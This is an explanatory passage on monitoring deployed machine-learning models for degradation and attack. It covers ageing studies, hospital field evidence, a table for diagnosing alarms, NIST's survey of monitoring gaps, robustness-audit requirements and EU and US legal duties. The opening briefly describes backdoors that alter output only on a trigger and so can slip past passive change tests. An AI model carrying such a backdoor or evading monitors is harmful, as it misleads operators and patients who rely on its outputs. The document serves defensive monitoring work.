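Scheduled attacks are still needed when a change test detects nothing. A backdoor may alter the output only when its trigger appears, and the test's probes may never reach the few servers that have a fault. A new attack can also succeed against a model that hasn't changed.

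## Monitoring in practice: evidence, diagnosis and legal duties

Anthropic's accounts of its own faults describe particular failures but don't show how often deployed models degrade. The 91% figure that later authors still repeat comes from simulated deployments.

### Simulated ageing

For *Temporal quality degradation in AI models* (2022), Vela, Sharp and colleagues collected 32 datasets that each covered several years. The datasets included flight delays at 15 airports, the prices of 11 shares, waiting times at four outpatient facilities, and the weather in Basel. The researchers tried four common types of model on each dataset: a linear regression, a random forest, gradient boosting and a neural network.

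For each simulated deployment, they picked a random date, trained the model on the year before it, and tested the model on data from some randomly chosen time later. They ran 20,000 of these simulations and compared the mean squared error (MSE) at age $dT$ with the error at the time of training, $t_0$:

$$E_{\text{rel}}(dT)=\frac{\mathrm{MSE}(t_0+dT)}{\mathrm{MSE}(t_0)}$$

A value of 2 means that the squared error has doubled, so the typical error is about 41% larger.

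Vela and colleagues observed degradation in 91% of the 128 combinations of model and dataset. Some models got worse gradually, while others stayed accurate for a year or more and then failed abruptly. In a third group, the median error changed little but the gap between the better and the worse predictions widened, so an operator who tracked only the median would miss the degradation.

They concluded that ageing is a separate phenomenon, which drift in the data can trigger but not fully explain. They cite a weather dataset on which the neural network became inaccurate after a year while the linear regression stayed accurate. That conclusion goes too far, because the risk of a frozen model depends only on the model and the distribution of inputs and correct answers. A lasting rise in risk therefore means that the distribution has changed. The comparison does show that the same change can make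 one model inaccurate while another stays accurate. For example, suppose a share trades between $50 and $60 during the training year and then climbs steadily to $90. A random forest averages values from its training data, so it can't predict a price above $60, whereas a linear regression can follow the trend. A drift metric computed from the share price would be the same for both models.

The 91% is also a poor estimate of how many deployed models degrade. Of the 32 datasets, 26 came from airports and shares, so many of the 128 results probably reflect the same events. All the models predicted numbers, and nobody retrained them. The figure counts the combinations of model and dataset that degraded, so it doesn't show how much their error rose. *High Time for Pathology AI*, a guide for hospital departments, warns readers not to treat the 91% as the proportion of pathology tools that will degrade,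 and describes degradation over time as a risk rather than a certainty.

### Evidence from hospitals

Most of the newer evidence comes from hospitals, and it is mixed. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) describes another study that tested models on past records, using 1.83 million hospital discharge records from Maryland for 2016 to 2018. Five models that predicted deaths in hospital got worse over time, which the study attributed to changes in the data and in the importance of different variables.

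*A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*, a 2026 review, reports that a COVID-19 diagnostic model in actual use kept an AUROC of about 0.70 for 19 weeks. AUROC is the chance that a model scores a random patient who has the disease higher than a random patient who doesn't, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The value varied between 0.66 and 0.74, so a hospital that looked at only two of those weeks could easily have concluded that the model was improving or failing.

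The most detailed field study, Kopanitsa's *Validation is not enough* (2026), followed four AI systems in routine use at one large healthcare organisation. It compared their performance before deployment with that in the first six months and afterwards. None kept the performance it had shown in validation.

Calibration usually deteriorated first, often before any detectable loss in the systems' ability to rank patients by risk. Suppose a model gives one group of patients a 10% risk and another a 30% risk, and the true risks fall to 5% and 15%. The model now overestimates both risks but still ranks the groups correctly, so its AUROC may not change. But a hospital that treats everyone with a predicted risk above 20% would be treating the second group, whose true risk is now 15%.

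Kopanitsa also found that degradation was more closely associated with changes in hospital routine than with changes in the patients. The useful warning signs were missing inputs and data latency, the delay before a measurement reaches the model. Tracking these doesn't require labels, but they are easy to overlook because a stability index computed only from the values that arrive doesn't account for missing ones. An operator should therefore track missing and late values directly.

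In medicine, outcome labels can be misleading as well as late, because doctors act on the predictions. Suppose a model correctly warns that 100 patients are about to deteriorate, and prompt treatment prevents this in 40 of them. Those 40 warnings then look false in the records, so the model's measured precision is 60%. If doctors get better at responding, measured precision falls further, even though the warnings are still correct.

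Kopanitsa studied four anonymous systems in one organisation, so the results can't establish how common these problems are. He also left out systems that staff retrained or adjusted during the study, so the results describe what happens when nobody intervenes. Some systems perform poorly without having degraded in the sense used here. Kopanitsa cites outside evaluations that found the Epic Sepsis Model, a widely used commercial product, had poor accuracy in routine use. A model that performs badly at a hospital from the first day has a poor baseline there, and the remedy may be to stop using it.

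### How well anyone has tested the monitors

Many hospitals would not notice such changes. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* cites a national sample of US hospitals in which 58.1% monitored AI after introducing it in 2024, and most of those had no continuous drift detection. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* cites a study that found surveillance plans from makers for only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

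There is little evidence that monitors work in practice. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, November 2026) reviewed 37 academic sources and 57 others, such as company websites and preprints. Of these 94 sources, 78 presented a monitoring approach or tool.

| Evidence that the approach works | Sources |
|---|---|
| No formal evaluation | 45 |
| Offline or controlled evaluation | 24 |
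| Evaluation in live production | 9 |

All but three of the 45 came from outside the academic literature. Their websites often give usage figures instead of results. One vendor, Superwise, reports having monitored more than 10 billion predictions, but a customer cannot tell from that figure how many failures it caught or how many of its alerts were false.

Naveed and colleagues excluded methods that nobody had used outside simulations and benchmarks. Their count therefore omits much of the academic research on drift detection, which offers careful experiments but no record of daily use. In medicine, too, researchers have proposed several drift monitors for AI, including CUSUM charts, but only a few reports describe monitoring in operation, according to *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, a 2026 feasibility study.

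Only two of the 94 sources monitored concept drift, while input drift, changes in predictions and operational measures such as speed were among the most common targets. The gap may be somewhat smaller than it looks, because many sources compared predictions with outcomes. This comparison reveals the harm from concept drift even if the sources don't use that term, but it is possible only where labels become available.

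The review's list of detection techniques has no category for perturbed inputs or simulated attacks. It defines monitoring as collecting and analyzing data from a running system, so active testing may have been outside its scope. Its nine live evaluations are therefore evidence about passive monitoring.

The review divides a system into five parts, from data preparation to the application that uses the outputs. No source covered all five, and only eight covered four. These gaps can make it harder to trace an alarm to its cause, because a fault in one part often shows up first in another. Naveed and colleagues found that software already does most of the detecting and alerting, while people still do most of the diagnosis.

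### Finding the cause of an alarm

Before looking for a cause, an operator should ask how likely the alarm is to be real. Suppose a model is degraded in one week out of 50, and a weekly test detects 80% of degraded weeks with a 5% false alarm rate. Real alarms then occur in 1.6% of weeks and false ones in 4.9%, so only about one alarm in four is real. If a second, independent test with the same error rates also raises an alarm, the chance that the model has degraded rises from about 25% to about 84%.

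Passive and active signals are especially useful together because they respond to different causes. The table below assumes that the active tests start from a fixed sample of inputs, so a change in live traffic can't affect them.

| Passive metrics | Active results | What to suspect | Next check | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed | Steady | New kinds of input, changed correct answers or a broken data feed | Look for missing, late or rescaled values, then label a random sample of recent inputs | Repair the data, or retrain if errors have risen and the data are sound |
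| Steady | Worse | An update that weakened the model on unusual inputs, or a stronger attack | Run the same tests on the release version | Roll back if only the current version is weaker, harden the model if both are weak |
| Changed | Worse | An update or a fault in the serving software, perhaps together with new inputs | Run both versions on old and new inputs | Restrict use during the investigation, then roll back or retrain |
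| Steady | Steady | No degradation, or a kind that neither set of tests covers | Label a random sample, and test the monitors on a deliberately damaged copy | Keep running, or restrict use and retrain if the labels show more errors |

These are starting points, and two causes can occur at once, but engineers can use the table to avoid choosing the wrong remedy.

Suppose a hospital's sepsis model relies on a blood test. The model errs on 8% of patients when the result is available and 20% when it isn't. The result is normally missing for 5% of patients, which gives an overall error rate of 8.6%. Then the laboratory changes its software, and results arrive later. The model now lacks them for 30% of patients, which raises the overall error rate to 11.6%. The active tests, which use stored records, show no change.

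The remedy is to repair the data feed. Retraining on the recent records might bring the error rate down for a while, but it would make the model rely less on a blood test that is still informative. Once somebody fixed the laboratory's software, the retrained model could well be worse than the original.

When both kinds of signal have moved, the engineer can separate the causes by testing two versions of the model on two sets of labeled inputs. Suppose these are the error rates:

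| | Inputs from before the alarm | Inputs from after the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Release version | 5% | 6% |
| Current version | 8% | 14% |

Errors on live traffic have risen from 5% to 14%. The new inputs alone account for one percentage point of the increase, which is how much worse the release version does on them. The update alone accounts for three. The other five appear only when the updated model runs on the new inputs, so testing either change by itself would have missed most of the increase. Rolling back the update would lower the error rate to 6%, so it is the obvious first step.

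Some monitoring systems make this kind of reasoning harder by merging their signals. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* describes CheXstray, a monitor for chest X-rays that combines information about the scan, the model's predicted probabilities and a compressed representation of the image into one drift score. This score is convenient for raising an alarm, but an engineer needs the separate components to find the cause, because a change of scanner and a change in the patients would call for different responses.

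The last row of the table is the most worrying because nothing prompts anyone to look. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, a 2026 article about the United Kingdom, discusses a case with this danger. If an AI system reports normal X-rays without a radiologist, the hospital loses the audits that compared one reading with another. The article suggests that radiologists re-read a random selection of the X-rays the system has called normal. Reports of harm would probably not be enough, according to the article, since staff rarely file them for medical devices. Even a small random check can be useful. If 1% of the "normal" X-rays are abnormal, a sample of 300 has about a 95% chance of including at least one abnormal X-ray.

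### Choosing a response and testing it

The response should depend on how much harm the model could do while the investigation continues. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare Administration and Clinical Informatics* lists the options as review, recalibration, retraining, restriction and withdrawal, chosen according to the level of risk. *High Time for Pathology AI* recommends setting a warning threshold and a stopping threshold in advance. For example, a laboratory might label more samples after a two-point rise in errors and, if patients were at risk, suspend the tool after a five-point rise.

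The two thresholds also need different standards of proof. Labeling 200 extra samples costs little, so weak evidence is enough to justify it. Suspending a tool over a false alarm is disruptive, but waiting for statistical certainty is worse if the tool is missing cancers. An operator can often avoid choosing between the two by restricting the model, for instance by sending the affected type of case to a person and letting the model handle the rest.

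Rolling back is usually the fastest remedy for a bad update, but it works only if the older version can still process current data. It also brings back any weakness that the update fixed. A customer of a hosted model can't roll back unless the provider still offers the old snapshot.

*High Time for Pathology AI* advises against retraining a model after every shift in the data and recommends investigating the cause first. *PRIME 2.0*, a checklist for AI in heart imaging, also recommends this, because the right repair depends on the cause. For example, if a model's predicted risks are all too high but it still ranks patients correctly, recalibrating its outputs may be enough, and is much less likely than retraining to disturb anything else. If the hospital had bought a different scanner, retraining on new data would make more sense.

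*PRIME 2.0* also requires the team to repeat every pre-deployment test after refining a model, since a repair can cause new errors elsewhere. Suppose engineers retrain a traffic-sign classifier on foggy photographs. Its accuracy in fog rises from 55% to 80%, but its accuracy at night drops from 90% to 83%. Rerunning only the fog test would show just the improvement. If a tenth of the photographs are foggy and half are taken at night, overall accuracy falls by one percentage point.

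The full set should include the simulated attacks and some inputs that were not used in the repair. The team should compare the results with the baseline from release, because almost any repair would look good compared with the broken version.

Before redeploying a retrained model, engineers also have to recalibrate any monitors whose reference values come from the old model's confidence or from disagreement between versions of it.

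### Gaps that NIST identified

In March 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a survey of the remaining obstacles to good monitoring. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (NIST AI 800-4; Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) draws on three workshops held in 2025 and a review of 87 papers. It records the problems experts raised, and doesn't set rules or recommend particular tests.

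It divides monitoring into six categories:

- Functionality: whether the system still works as intended.
- Operations: whether the service stays available and consistent.
- Human factors: how people interact with the system, and whether its outputs are transparent and of high quality.
- Security: whether the system is open to attack or misuse.
- Compliance: whether it follows laws and other rules.
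- Large-scale impacts: what it does to people and society more widely.

Robustness falls under both functionality and security. If an organisation assigns these to separate teams, one team may have the passive metrics and the other the results of simulated attacks, leaving nobody with both sets of results needed to use the diagnosis table above.

For functionality, Rao and colleagues list the choice of baselines and thresholds as a gap, an area that has had too little attention. They list the shortage of reliable correct answers, the difficulty of detecting drift and the cost of tracking performance over long periods as barriers. How often to monitor is an open question. One participant asked whether "continuous" really means continuous, and others asked whether new evaluations should follow a schedule or respond to events.

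Sequential tests have partly closed the first gap, but whoever is responsible for the consequences of errors must still set the tolerance. This may be why the gap persists in practice.

Several other problems have little to do with statistics, and a better drift detector wouldn't solve them. Participants said it was unclear what to do after finding an anomaly, or who was responsible for fixing it. Monitoring can expose private information in users' conversations. Companies may also have little reason to pay for it, or to tell others what they find.

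Rao and colleagues focus on generative AI and included only papers released by June 2025, so some of their entries describe the field as it was about a year and a half ago. The complaint about missing labels is the least outdated, because the delay usually comes from waiting for real-world outcomes rather than from the software.

### What a robustness audit would ask for

The October 2026 auditing study by Owotogbe and colleagues offers an answer to the question of timing. They derived 43 requirements for robustness audits from 74 earlier studies, asked 128 practitioners to rate them, and added a 44th in response to the comments.

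Under these requirements, an operator must reassess robustness at planned intervals and after important changes, such as retraining, a failure, or the publication of a new attack. Doing both makes sense because event-driven tests catch an update on the day it happens, and scheduled tests catch changes that nobody announced. Passive metrics can run continuously between tests, since they need much less computation than a full set of attacks.

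The operator must also state what it monitors, how often, and what change will trigger an investigation. It should check automated alerts before treating them as evidence of degradation. Its logs have to contain enough to reconstruct a failure, including the model's inputs, outputs, settings and version. Engineers need the version to fill in the two-by-two table of models and inputs. The operator should keep a record of each problem until a new test shows that the repair worked or someone formally accepts the risk. It should also be able to pause the system or return to an earlier version.

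The extra requirement is that auditors should identify any models, data and services from other companies, and report how far lack of access to them limits the audit's conclusions. A firm that builds on a hosted language model might have excellent records of its prompts but be unable to tell which model processed them.

Practitioners agreed or strongly agreed with the requirements in 81% of all ratings, and in 83% of the ratings for monitoring. But these ratings only measure whether the requirements sound sensible, since nobody has yet tried them in real audits. The sample was also inexperienced. Of the 128 respondents, 57% were between 18 and 24, and only 29 had monitored robustness after deployment. One respondent warned against overburdening low-risk systems, which is reasonable, since a shop that uses AI to suggest products hardly needs the same schedule of test attacks as a hospital.

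### Legal duties in the European Union

The EU's AI Act turns some of these ideas into obligations for high-risk systems, a category that includes AI for hiring, credit scoring and many medical devices. Article 15 requires these systems to be suitably accurate, robust and secure against cyberattacks throughout their lifecycle. Where appropriate, the measures against attacks must cover inputs designed to make the model err and tampering with training data. Owotogbe and colleagues note that a provider that breaches its obligations can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

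Article 72 of the Act requires the provider, meaning the company that develops the AI system or sells it under its own name, to set up and document monitoring that is proportionate to the risks. The provider must collect and analyse data on the AI system's performance throughout its life to check whether it still complies with the Act. The data may come from the organisations that use the AI system or from other sources.

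Neither article applies yet. The Act as passed in 2024 set starting dates of 2 August 2026 for most high-risk uses and 2 August 2027 for AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices. In 2026 the EU agreed to postpone these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

Article 72 requires providers to collect data "actively and systematically", but this need not involve active monitoring in the sense used here, because a provider could gather performance data from every customer without creating any new test inputs. Neither article explicitly requires providers to keep perturbing or attacking a model after release.

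There is still a good argument that some providers will have to test their deployed systems by attacking them. Article 72 requires evidence of *continuing* compliance, and Article 15's requirements include resistance to deliberately misleading inputs. Live traffic can't supply that evidence if nobody has attacked the system yet, and results from before release are weak evidence about a model that the provider has since retrained. But both articles allow measures to be proportionate. A provider whose model has a mathematical guarantee against the relevant attack, or whose inputs no outsider can influence, could reasonably argue that further attacks would add nothing. Regulators and courts will have to decide when such testing is required.

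The Act is more explicit about providers of the most capable general-purpose models, those it classes as posing systemic risk. Article 55 requires them to carry out and document adversarial testing, but doesn't specify how often they must repeat the tests after release.

### The position in the United States

The FDA relies more on recommendations. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* notes that the agency's guidelines for medical software stress continued evaluation, including statistically valid monitoring of performance in real use. In draft guidance from January 2025, the FDA also encouraged makers of AI devices to describe their plans for monitoring performance after release. Such guidance isn't binding. Makers must by law report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions, but this duty applies only once something has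 gone wrong.

A predetermined change control plan comes closer to requiring tests after release. As *PRIME 2.0* explains, the maker describes in advance the changes it intends to make and how it will make them. If the FDA accepts the plan, the maker can update the model within the plan's limits without a new application each time. If the plan's checks included simulated noise or attacks, the maker would have to run them on every such update. But the FDA has no general rule that makers must perturb or attack a model on the market.

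*A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025) goes further, proposing that the US Department of Defense regard its own AI systems as assured only while someone maintains that assurance. It calls for revalidation at intervals or after particular events, and describes adversarial testing as essential for critical systems. The framework is a proposal and not law, but a buyer can write such conditions into a contract without waiting for a regulator.
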